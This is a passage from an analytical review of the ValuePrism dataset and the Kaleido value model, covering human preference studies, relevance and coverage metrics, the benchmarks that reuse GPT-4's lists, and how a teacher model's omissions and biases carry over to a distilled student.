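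| Kaleido 770M | 57.9% | 67.3% | 60.8% | 8.2 |
| Kaleido 220M | 44.9% | 59.0% | 50.8% | 8.1 |
| Kaleido 60M | 32.0% | 53.0% | 37.1% | 8.5 |
| 3B, longer lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
| 3B, shorter lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 5.0 |
| 3B without the relevance filter | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 11.2 |
| 3B without the similarity filter | 50.0% | 60.5% | 52.9% | 8.2 |
| 3B trained to write the whole list at once | 42.5% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
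| GPT-3.5 | 39.5% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 7.0 |

The three largest versions beat GPT-4 on every question. Each win rate is based on 400 judgments, and if workers had no preference, it would fall between about 45% and 55% in 95% of cases by chance. The default version's overall win rate of 55.5% is at the edge of that range. The 770M and 11B versions' overall wins are clearer, and so are all three versions' wins on coverage. The three versions' overall win rates are within three points of each other, too close to rank them from this table.

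Fleiss' kappa for agreement between workers was .17 for overall preference, .39 for coverage and .05 for accuracy. Skewed data could explain the low kappas in the quality study but not here, since most of the votes split fairly evenly between the two lists. On accuracy, two workers comparing the same pair of lists gave the same answer 46% of the time. Excluding ties, they agreed 54% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

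Low agreement doesn't invalidate the result, because 400 noisy votes can still reveal a small shared preference. But if one list had contained plain mistakes, both workers should usually have noticed them and picked the other list. For accuracy this hardly happened, so something other than visible mistakes probably produced the 59% to 63% win rates.

Workers seem to have judged longer lists as more accurate, even though they were asked about mistakes and proportions. The 3B version with looser settings wrote 11.1 items per list and won on accuracy 69.0% of the time, ten points more than the default. But looser settings let through candidates that the default rejects as less relevant or too repetitive, so they should lower the share of relevant items or at best leave it unchanged. The version with no relevance filter also beat the default on accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues mention earlier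 findings that people prefer longer outputs with more varied wording.

The default version of Kaleido listed 8.2 items on average, 17% more than GPT-4's 7.0. No version of Kaleido that wrote shorter lists than GPT-4 beat GPT-4 on any question.

Length alone can't explain the workers' preferences, since the 60M version wrote 8.5 items and won only 32.0% of the time overall. GPT-3.5 wrote 8.0 and also lost clearly. Workers did notice when a list was bad, but among decent lists they appear to have favored the longer one. Comparing Kaleido's seven best candidates with GPT-4's seven would settle the question, but that comparison is missing.

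### Why the student might win

Sorensen and colleagues call it unintuitive that a student should surpass its teacher, and they suggest two reasons why Kaleido did. Kaleido is still a fairly large model and may have become a strong specialist by generalizing from its many training examples. The relevance score may also act as a critic that discards poor candidates. They also note that other specialized students have surpassed their teachers, such as GPT-2 XL in West and colleagues' commonsense work. Sorensen gave the same explanations in 2025.

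Specialization alone doesn't explain why the student beat GPT-4. The team trained another 3-billion-parameter model on the same data to write the whole list in one go, as GPT-4 does, and it beat GPT-4 only 42.5% of the time. The student's gain came from generating 100 candidates and filtering them, while GPT-4 wrote a single unfiltered list. A fairer comparison would generate many lists with GPT-4, merge them, and apply the same filters.

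The results suggest that the relevance score helps as a critic. Without the relevance filter, the 3B version wrote 11.2 items per list and won 51.9% of the time overall. With the filter on loose settings, it wrote 11.1 and won 58.0%. The lists were almost the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference, and the filtered version did better on all three questions. But a six-point gap between two sets of 400 votes could still be chance.

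Kaleido's relevance score learned only from what GPT-4 did and didn't list, whereas the critic of West and colleagues learned from human judgments. Filtering out candidates unlike GPT-4's choices probably removes many of the student's errors, but it provides no independent check on GPT-4's mistakes.

### Does the score match human judgments of relevance?

The team collected 18 human judgments on each of about 700 considerations and compared the share of people who called each one relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlation was positive but weak, between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on the version. At 0.30, the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in that share from one consideration to another.

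The correlation is weak partly because of the test. GPT-4 had listed all the items, and people called about 94% of them relevant (inferred from the agreement statistics), so there was little variation to predict. The judgments were also noisy. The raters' kappa was .073, and a rough correction for noise suggests that even a perfect measure of relevance would have reached a correlation of only about 0.77. The correlation would probably have been higher if the test had included plainly irrelevant items.

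The correlation with people's judgments of relevance didn't improve with model size. The 60M version reached 0.28, although it identified GPT-4's items only 66% of the time. The 11B version identified them 89% of the time but had the lowest correlation, 0.25. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest model gives overconfident scores, and they would like to train on human relevance scores in future.

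### Adding the list up

A list gives no verdict, but the team shows how to compute one:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) · V(v|a), summed over every consideration v on the list

V(v|a) is Kaleido's valence for the consideration, given as probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". The formula multiplies these by the relevance score and adds the results. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for three items in the speeding case.

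| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Well-being | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Duty to obey the law | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.76 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Share of the total | | 32% | 60% | 8% |

The result leans against the drive, and users can see which items caused this. They can also set an item's weight to zero. In this example, setting the weight of safety to zero changes the result to 48% for the drive and 42% against.

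The formula has two weaknesses. It weights each item by relevance, which measures how typical the item is of GPT-4's lists, so a minor but distinctive consideration can outweigh a serious one. It also counts the same consideration more than once. Including the right to safety in the list, with the same invented scores as safety, raises the share against the drive from 60% to 68% without adding a new reason. The similarity filter doesn't prevent this, because it never compares a right with a value.

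Sorensen and colleagues tested the formula on four sets of human moral judgments from Delphi's training data. Kaleido had not been trained on any of these judgments. It matched them 77.9% and 75.4% of the time on two of the sets, where always giving the most common answer would score about 50%. On the other two, including Social Chemistry 101, it scored less than two percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would. A simple statistical adjustment raised its score on Social Chemistry 101 from 48.2% to 63.0%. Delphi, which had been trained on such judgments, scored between 78.0% and 86.5% on the four sets.

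The shares may be more useful as a sign of disagreement than as a verdict. When they are spread out, as in the example, the judgment depends on which consideration a person puts first. The team measured the spread with entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the weight and highest when all answers have equal weight. Entropy tended to be higher for situations that other researchers had classed as morally ambiguous, and for norms that annotators thought fewer than half of people would accept.

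Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, found Kaleido's valence less useful for a related task, choosing the chatbot response that best fits a given profile, such as high on care and low on authority. They scored each response by adding Kaleido's probability of "supports" to half its probability of "either", then chose the response closest to the profile. Kaleido did only marginally better than choosing at random. The task was very different from Kaleido's training because it involved assessing whole chatbot replies, some for qualities like verbosity. Even the best small-model method they tried was right only about 59% of the time.

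### The test for contrived balance

A model trained to find considerations on both sides might invent a case for something indefensible, much like false balance in journalism. To test for this, the team wrote 20 situations after it had finished developing the system. Ten were bad actions that the team thought no reasonable consideration could support, such as genocide and neglecting your child. The other ten were good actions that it thought nothing could count against, such as making a friend smile. Kaleido produced no supporting considerations for the bad actions and no opposing ones for the good actions.

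Sorensen and colleagues call this limited evidence, and the sample is small. A system that made up a reason in one of every ten such cases would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. Several of the descriptions also rule out any excuse, such as "Killing someone without cause" and "Lying to someone just to hurt them".

Ordinary and slightly odd situations, like those in the dataset, would be a harder test for the model. In one of the team's ten randomly chosen examples of its output, for "Showing my blind child a picture", Kaleido listed creativity in favor, on the grounds that a picture would help the child to "view the world through new eyes".

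## What the teacher leaves out and how to measure it

The two human studies of ValuePrism don't show how many blind spots GPT-4 has, where a blind spot is a consideration that people raise but GPT-4 rarely or never lists. The agreement study's 30% rate of missing perspectives overstates how common they are, because many of the comments named nothing specific. Measuring them requires a list of what people would raise on their own and a rule for comparing GPT-4's list with it.

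### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, express the comparison as two ratios. Let O_H be the set of perspectives on a question that people support or find defensible, and O_M the set that a model produces. Then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

The bars count the items in a set, and ∩ picks out the items in both sets. Coverage is a form of recall and validity a form of precision. Both use the considerations that people raise as the reference, which a researcher can collect, but the result depends on which people the researcher asks.

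Suppose people who think about the speeding case raise the five considerations below. These considerations are invented, but GPT-4 generated the entries on the right.

| What people raise | GPT-4's matching entries |
| --- | --- |
| Danger to other road users | Safety; Right to safety; Duty to drive responsibly |
| The wife's health | Well-being; Right to access healthcare |
| Obeying the law | Respect for the law; Duty to obey the law |
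| A crash could kill the wife too | None |
| Calling an ambulance instead | None |

GPT-4's eighth entry, the duty to protect one's family, has no match on the left. Merging repeated entries leaves GPT-4 with four distinct considerations, three of which match. Coverage is 3/5 (60%) and validity is 3/4 (75%).

Both numbers depend on the evaluators' choices as well as on GPT-4's output. Without merging paraphrases, seven of GPT-4's eight entries match and validity rises to 88%. GPT-4's explanation of safety mentions "everyone on the road", which could include the wife, so a lenient judge would count the fourth row as covered and raise coverage to 80%. If nobody on the panel had thought of an ambulance, coverage would be 75% instead of 60% for the same list. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to remove paraphrases, explain how they match meanings, and say who proposed the reference views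 and who judged them defensible.

They also want the two ratios reported together, because a model can raise its coverage by writing more. If GPT-4 had attached all 4,200 value names in ValuePrism to the speeding case, its coverage would have been nearly complete and its validity close to zero.

Coverage counts every consideration equally. If 80 people in 100 think of the ambulance and two think of the crash, missing either one lowers a list's coverage by the same 20 points. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for views that few people hold, since the overall score can be high even when those views are missing.

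Overton pluralism is the goal of covering the whole range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works that pursue this goal with a clear human reference. All four treat the reference population as a single group, without separate results for countries or social groups.

### Models use a narrower set of values

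The most detailed comparison for everyday dilemmas comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with readers' verdicts and reasons. Because language models train on Reddit, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each post, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma.

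They then asked ten models for a verdict and a reason on each dilemma, as many times as people had commented on it. The models were GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic, and one each from the Llama, Mistral, DBRX and Qwen families.

Russo and colleagues used Kaleido to find the values in the reasons. It returned 3,783 different expressions from the human and model texts together, many of them too specific to count, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". Software grouped the expressions by similarity, GPT-4o-mini named the groups, and five annotators revised them into 60 values.

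| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each side's ten most frequent values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

People and models share nine of their top ten values, but models mention the most common ones far more often than people do. Normalized entropy measures this concentration for each dilemma, and is 0 if every mention is of one value and 1 if the mentions are spread evenly across values. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was widest in dilemmas that divided readers.

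Russo and colleagues name inclusivity, convenience and communication as the values that models most underuse, and put the gap for inclusivity at 41% of the models' rate. The 41% figure doesn't fit their other results. The 50 values outside the models' top ten make up about 65% of people's mentions and 18% of the models', so people use them about 3.5 times as often on average, and at least one of them must have a gap of 250% or more. The top-ten shares are probably more reliable.

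Using Kaleido to extract the values could bias the comparison in either direction. Kaleido learned its vocabulary from GPT-4, so it may miss or mislabel values that commenters appeal to but GPT-4 rarely names, which would make people's values look narrower than they are. But Reddit comments are messier than a model's writing, and mistakes on messy text would scatter people's mentions over more categories and make their values look broader.

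The study also compares a crowd of people with models that answer the same question many times, and a crowd will nearly always give more varied answers. This is the relevant comparison for ValuePrism because one model wrote all of its lists, which were meant to capture what many people would consider.

A second study, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), found a difference in emphasis. Kirgis had 21 models rate how morally wrong 116 short scenes were, from 0 to 4. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans, published in 2015.

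In each scene, someone violates one of the concerns in Moral Foundations Theory. For care, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. For loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did, and for authority, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after curfew. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. The models still ranked the concerns in roughly the same order as people did.

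For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones and put less weight on loyalty and authority. Kirgis can't say which stage of training causes this, but one guess in the paper is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. The newest of the 21 models came out in the first half of 2025, so the trend may have changed since. If it hasn't, regenerating ValuePrism with a stronger teacher probably wouldn't bring the dataset's leanings closer to the American public's.

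Neither study examined ValuePrism or tested the version of GPT-4 that wrote its lists, and the tasks were different. Russo and colleagues asked for a verdict and a reason, which invites a model to name only its main value, while the ValuePrism prompt asked for every value that people might hold. Kirgis asked for ratings, and a model that rates a broken curfew as not very serious might still list respect for parents when asked which values are relevant. ValuePrism does contain entries such as "Respect for authority" and "Tradition", but it is unknown whether GPT-4 raised them as often as people would.

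A teacher may give an incomplete list even when the prompt asks for everything, though. *POW* (2025) audited which political positions models would argue for on request. Most were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian views of the left or right, or for views that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. Most would argue for more extreme versions of their own left-liberal default. A teacher with the same limits would leave out some of the reasons people give.

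### The check against the Universal Declaration

Sorensen and colleagues directly checked ValuePrism against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reasoning that an ideal dataset of rights would include every right in the declaration. They extracted 41 rights from the text by hand. For each one, they used an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, to find the 20 closest rights in ValuePrism. They then read these candidates and decided whether any matched. They found matches for 40 of the 41 rights (97.5%).

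The one right without a match protects people from interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence and from attacks on their reputation. The search probably missed a match, because *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a health benchmark that reuses ValuePrism's lists, includes "Right to privacy" among the considerations for "Chestfeeding an infant child". The Declaration puts several protections in one sentence, and the entailment model may have found no single entry close enough to all of them.

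Several of the 40 matches are loose. The researchers counted "The right to protection" as a match for the family's entitlement to protection by society and the state, and "Right to access services" as a match for equal access to public service. They also accepted "The right to freedom" for the entitlement to a social and international order in which everyone's rights can be realized, and "Legal autonomy" for the rule that only the law may limit a person's rights, and only for certain purposes. Without these four, the result would be 36 of 41, or 88%.

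The bigger limitation is that the check searches the whole corpus at once. A right counts as present if it appears in any of ValuePrism's 49,000 entries for rights. Suppose that the right to seek asylum bears on 200 of the 31,000 situations and GPT-4 listed it for only one. The check would record a match, although GPT-4 left the right out of the other 199 lists where it belonged. The average list has only 1.58 rights, so GPT-4 must have chosen a few for each situation and passed over others, and the check can't show whether it chose well. To find out, the team could have picked situations where a particular right plainly matters and counted how many of their lists include it.

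The test also covers only rights, not values or duties, and rights make up 22% of the entries. The Declaration is easy to match because it states rights in general terms and almost certainly appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 is much more likely to miss concerns that matter to a small community and rarely appear in print, and there is no official list of those.

### When ValuePrism is the answer key

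Other researchers have since used GPT-4's lists as the reference for judging how well models cover human values. They usually call the dataset Value Kaleidoscope, or VK, after the paper that introduced it.

The scoring comes from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues. A model writes a comment on a situation from ValuePrism. For each consideration on GPT-4's list, an entailment model compares every sentence of the comment with GPT-4's explanation of that consideration, and chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral. The consideration counts as covered if entailment is the likeliest of the three for at least one sentence:

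covered(e) = 1 if some sentence sᵢ entails e, and 0 otherwise

Here e is GPT-4's explanation and s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences of the comment. A situation's score is the share of its considerations that are covered, and the final score is the average over situations. Feng and colleagues used 3,132 situations.

This is the coverage formula from above, with GPT-4 in place of the people. In the speeding case, suppose a model's comment makes all five points in the first table and the entailment model recognizes every match. The comment scores 88%, because its points about other road users, the wife's health and the law cover seven of GPT-4's eight entries. Its points about a crash killing the wife and about calling an ambulance don't raise its score, because GPT-4 listed neither, so a comment that left both out would also score 88%.

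The same problem arises in the paper's example of "taking down 4chan", a notorious web forum. One of the smaller models generated the comment that closing the forum might backfire by pushing users to more hidden places. Feng and colleagues present this as a new perspective beyond the usual ones about free speech and private companies. The comment earned credit only if GPT-4 had generated a similar one in 2023.

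The score does not measure validity, so a model is not penalized for adding irrelevant or silly points. It also counts a point several times if GPT-4 repeated it. On the speeding case, a comment that discussed only the danger to other road users could score 3/8, while one that discussed only the duty to one's family could score at most 1/8. A comment that copied GPT-4's own explanations would score close to 100%, so no model under test can score much higher than GPT-4's own lists would.

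The same standard is also rather strict about wording. GPT-4's explanations are one to three sentences long, and a single sentence of the comment has to imply the whole explanation. "Think of the other drivers" raises the issue of safety but doesn't imply that high speed makes accidents more likely. This is probably one reason ordinary answers score only around 20%.

Three teams have published results with this method. In Feng and colleagues' system, Modular Pluralism, six small models, each trained on news or social media posts from the political left, centre or right, first comment on the situation. A larger model then summarizes their comments. With Meta's Llama 2 as the larger model, coverage rose from 17.1% to 29.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version and from 19.3% to 36.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but fell slightly, from 16.8% to 15.0%, for the smallest version.

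Shetty and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism on health with VITAL. The dataset includes 1,649 situations, such as donating a kidney or abstaining from vaccination, with an average of 7.24 considerations each. Modular Pluralism did worse on VITAL than a one-line instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. The instruction did better on all eight instruction-trained models, and the highest score, 40.6%, came from Google's Gemma-7B with the instruction.

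*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) picks the six most relevant values for a situation from a pool of 31. It generates one comment for each value by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with that value, and a main model then combines the comments. It scored between 30.7% and 43.8% on VITAL and had the best result on five of seven models.

The table gives the scores with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the main model.

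| Method | General situations | Health situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| Instruction to reflect diverse values | – | 33.0% |
| Modular Pluralism, as Feng and colleagues report it | 29.4% | – |
| Modular Pluralism, as others report it | 22.2% | 14.8% |
| Ethos, which has the model play several roles | 30.0% | 22.3% |
| VISPA | 30.3% | 35.3% |

The general scores all come from situations in ValuePrism, but the two figures for Modular Pluralism differ by seven points. VISPA leads Ethos by only 0.3 points on these scores, so the general results don't establish a ranking among the newer methods.

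The choice of entailment model matters even more. When Feng and colleagues repeated their test of ChatGPT with a second entailment model, WANLI, the score for Modular Pluralism rose from 29.0% to 54.9% on the same task. Modular Pluralism also worked better on the instruction-trained ChatGPT than on its counterpart without that training when scored with the first entailment model, but worse when scored with WANLI.

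Length also affects the score, as Shetty and colleagues noticed, because every extra sentence is another chance to entail something. Their figures for 32 combinations of model and method give a correlation of about 0.8 between the average number of sentences and coverage, so length accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in coverage, although some of the longer answers no doubt contain more ideas as well. Gemma's top score came from answers of almost 18 sentences. The shortest answers, about five sentences each, came from ChatGPT with Modular Pluralism and covered 18.1%.

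Zheng and colleagues included face, karma, honor, spirituality, Ubuntu and Confucian ethics in the VISPA pool because earlier systems represented such traditions poorly. But the benchmark scores comments against a GPT-4 reference, so a comment that explains what karma implies for a patient's decision can raise the score only if one of its sentences implies something GPT-4 wrote. A model could therefore get better at representing these traditions without scoring higher, and could even lose points if the new material displaced a sentence about autonomy.

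These scores are best read as a measure of how much of GPT-4's 2023 output a model reproduces in its own words. They have some use, because most of GPT-4's considerations are sensible and a comment that covers only 15% of them has probably missed something. Feng and colleagues also had five people compare 100 pairs of answers. The annotators found Modular Pluralism's answers more pluralistic than the alternatives', which agrees with the paper's automatic scores. But a high score doesn't establish that a model covers what people would raise. Wu and Bodhwani include both Modular Pluralism and VITAL in their survey, but not among the four works they classify as being about covering the range of human views. This fits their requirement that the reference come from people.

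*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate benchmark with the same name as the dataset, written in capitals as VALUEPRISM. It has 50 clinical dilemmas, each reviewed by two physicians, and uses a model's choices to infer how much weight the model gives to autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. It cites Sorensen and colleagues on pluralism but has no connection to the lists that GPT-4 wrote. Because it fixes the four values in advance, it measures priorities and can't reveal an omitted consideration. Anyone searching for results on "ValuePrism" from May 2026 onwards needs to check which of the two they have found.

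### References built from people

The alternative is to let people supply the reference, as OvertonBench does. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits the benchmark to Poole-Dayan, Sorensen (ValuePrism's lead author) and three others. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), it measures how well viewpoints are represented, using set coverage as in the first ratio above, and bases the measure on human judgments. If people raise the ambulance and a model doesn't, this kind of test counts the omission against the model, whereas a test that uses GPT-4's list as the key would not detect it.

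PluralEval starts from online discussions among people. Software extracts the individual opinions in each discussion and groups similar ones, and a model then judges which groups an answer expresses. Wu and Bodhwani warn that researchers should check automated judges against people, especially on perspectives the model may not have learned well. A judge with the same blind spots as GPT-4 could miss a view even when the answer states it.

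In another design, which uses book reviews, Majer and colleagues compare a model's output with a held-out sample of human reviews of the same size. This is a fair standard because one group of people doesn't raise everything another group does. If a second panel covers 70% of what the first panel said about the speeding case, a model that covers 60% is close to human performance, though it would look poor if the standard were full coverage.

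All of these methods need enough participants to catch the rarer considerations. If one person in 20 would think of a certain consideration, the chance that it appears on at least one of n independent lists is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 people and 95% for 60. In ValuePrism's agreement study, about 45 people judged each claim. If that many people had first written down their own considerations, the study would have had a 90% chance of catching such a consideration, and the team could have computed GPT-4's coverage for all 100 situations.

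## How omissions and leanings reach the student

If GPT-4 leaves a consideration off its lists, Kaleido will usually leave it off too, because training pushes the student's probabilities towards the proportions in the teacher's text. Other steps can make this worse. The relevance task can teach Kaleido that an omitted consideration is irrelevant, and a program that always picks the most likely output exaggerates any imbalance in its data. Flan-T5, the model the team fine-tuned to make Kaleido, also had its own leanings. A teacher model can sometimes pass on a preference through text that never mentions it.

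### Copying the teacher's proportions

The fine-tuning loss averages over the teacher's samples, and it is lowest when the student's probability for each output matches that output's frequency in the data. If GPT-4 lists a consideration 2% of the time, Kaleido learns to list it about as often.

About 586 of the 732 variants of stealing bread should be in the training set, which holds 80% of the situations. If GPT-4 included a duty to ask for help before stealing in 2% of its lists for these variants, the duty would appear in about 12 lists. (The 2% is invented, and so are the other probabilities in this example.) At seven considerations per list, these variants yield about 4,100 examples for the generation task, and the duty is the correct answer in 0.29% of them. A student that matches the data will write the duty in 0.29% of its attempts, so it has about a 2% chance of writing it at least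 once in seven attempts.

But Kaleido uses beam search to collect the 100 most probable candidates instead of drawing considerations at random. Fewer than 100 different strings can each have a probability above 1%, so a perfect search would keep all of those. At seven items per list, a 1% share corresponds to a consideration that GPT-4 lists in 7% of similar situations. Below 1%, whether a consideration is kept depends on how probable the other candidates are and how consistently GPT-4 worded it. Suppose the hundredth candidate has a probability of 0.1%. The duty to ask for help, at 0.29%, is kept if GPT-4 always used the same name for it. If GPT-4 used four names equally often, each has about 0.07%, and all four are lost. Duties are most at risk because GPT-4 gave them the most varied names.

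A candidate that survives the search still has to pass the relevance filter. Its score is p / (p + q), where p is how often GPT-4 lists the consideration for this kind of situation and q is its chance of coming up as a negative example. If negative examples are drawn at random, q is roughly how often GPT-4 lists the consideration across the whole dataset. A duty that appears in 2% of the bread lists and 0.2% of all lists scores 0.91, so the filter probably keeps it. If honesty appears in 2% of the bread lists but 10% of all lists, it scores 0.17 and is probably removed. The filter therefore tends to remove general considerations that GPT-4 seldom applied to this kind of case, whether or not people would apply them.

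The tuning of the thresholds also works against rare items. Sorensen and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score against GPT-4's lists:

F1 = 2 × (items on both lists) / (length of Kaleido's list + length of GPT-4's list)

Adding an item always raises the bottom of this fraction by 1, but raises the top by 2 only if GPT-4 also listed the item. On average, adding it raises the score only if GPT-4's chance of listing it is more than half the current score. The default version of Kaleido scored 0.51, so an item has to appear in roughly a quarter of GPT-4's lists to be worth including. The team's measure also gives credit for shared words, so this figure is rough, but a consideration at 2% is far below it.

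Omissions are harder to make up for when the dataset has no closely similar situations. Each situation has only one list, so a consideration that GPT-4 would include 2% of the time has a 98% chance of being absent. Kaleido can then learn it only from loosely similar situations.

### Omissions that turn into wrong answers

In the generation task, an omission only means that Kaleido gets no example of the consideration. An omission can do more harm in the relevance task, because the "irrelevant" examples are drawn at random and can include a consideration that GPT-4 wrongly left out.

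The damage this does depends on how often GPT-4 included the consideration. In the table, a consideration matters in 100 similar situations, and the random draw supplies it for 5% of the situations where GPT-4 omitted it. All the numbers are invented.

| Lists that include it | "Relevant" examples | False "irrelevant" examples | Relevance the student learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 2.5 | 95% |
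| 10 of 100 | 10 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 2 of 100 | 2 | 4.9 | 29% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

In the third row, Kaleido learns that the consideration is probably irrelevant, although it matters every time. It will then filter the consideration out of its own lists and give the wrong answer to a user who asks about it.

False negatives mainly affect considerations that GPT-4 lists often but inconsistently. For example, GPT-4 might list respect for elders whenever a grandparent appears but omit it when someone wants to move abroad and leave ageing parents behind. Specific items such as the right to seek asylum are affected less because they are rarely drawn as negatives. A consideration that GPT-4 never listed for any situation can't be a false negative, since the negatives come from GPT-4's own lists. Kaleido was never trained on it as either a positive or a negative example, so its score depends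 on what it learned about similar words. Such a consideration, once somebody names it, can therefore be easier for Kaleido to judge correctly than one GPT-4 listed inconsistently.

### Exaggerated imbalances

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that models often end up more one-sided than their training data. A student may therefore become more one-sided than its teacher.

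They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, the researchers built 11 training corpora in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and computed an agreement score for each:

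agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model's answer matches the first group's majority, and n₂ is the same for the second group. A score of 0.5 means no leaning. If 70% of the corpus comes from Democrats and the model scores 0.85, it has exaggerated the imbalance by 15 points.

The researchers compared five training paths, all of which began with ordinary fine-tuning. One path stopped there, two added either direct preference optimization (DPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and two added both in opposite orders. DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In GRPO, the model writes several answers and training reinforces those with an above-average reward.

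The table gives the average exaggeration over the three models, three pairs of groups and eight unbalanced mixtures. The highest possible average is 25 points. The last column comes from a further experiment on the Democrat-Republican questions, in which the researchers retrained models with leanings of every strength on each of the 11 mixtures.

| Training path | Exaggeration on trained questions | Exaggeration on new questions | Starting models that no mixture brought back to balance |
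| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 15 points | −5 points | 0 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 17 points | −7 points | At most 6 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 9 points | −8 points | At most 6 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 13 points | −9 points | 10 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4 points | −10 points | 17 of 33 |

Every path exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered by the training data. On new questions, the models leaned the same way as the corpus but less strongly, which is why those numbers are negative. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores on the trained questions stayed close to the mixture.

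Much of the exaggeration after ordinary fine-tuning probably arises because the test records only the student's most likely answer. If 70% of the examples for a question give the Democratic answer, a student that matches the data gives that answer a probability of 70%. The test then records the Democratic answer to every such question, so the student scores 1.0 instead of 0.7.

Liu and colleagues checked for this with a second score that uses all of the model's probabilities. The exaggeration shrank, most of all for ordinary fine-tuning, but did not disappear. Some of what remained may come from the second score itself, because on many of the questions the two groups gave similar answers overall, despite their different majorities. If Democrats split 55 to 45 on a question and Republicans 45 to 55, for example, a model at 70 to 30 leans further than the Democrats do, and the score counts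 it as fully Democratic.

For Kaleido, the clearest risk is in the valence labels. Suppose GPT-4 marks honesty as opposing a white lie 70% of the time and as "either" 30% of the time. Kaleido's top label would then be "opposes" for nearly all white lies. The label probabilities would still show the 30%, and the team's formula for adding up a list uses those probabilities. Beam search doesn't preserve such minority shares, because it returns the likeliest considerations however small their lead over the rest.

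The last column of the table is more encouraging. The team made Kaleido by fine-tuning alone, and models trained that way are the easiest to correct. A second round of fine-tuning on a nearly balanced corpus (between 40% and 60% from each group) removed whatever leaning a model started with. DPO on a balanced corpus left the models close to where they had started, and it needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct the extreme ones. But Liu and colleagues could define balance because they had two groups and a survey. To balance the considerations that bear on a situation, somebody would first have to find out which ones people raise.

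### What the student brings from its own pretraining

Before the ValuePrism team fine-tuned Flan-T5, Google had trained it on a large body of text, and that training may have left preferences that GPT-4's lists didn't overwrite. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leftover preferences in reward models, which score responses by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. To build a reward model, they fine-tune an existing language model on pairs of responses that people have compared.

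The researchers studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score every word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the results. In earlier work on the same question, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

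Half of the 54 questions were positive, like this one, and half were negative, such as a request to name the worst thing ever. On the positive questions, the Llama group ranked agency words (success, skills, capability) higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words (love, friends, relationships) higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. On average, the Gemma group's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group's included 3.7 and 2.3. The same split appeared in the original Gemma and Llama models, before they were tuned to follow instructions.

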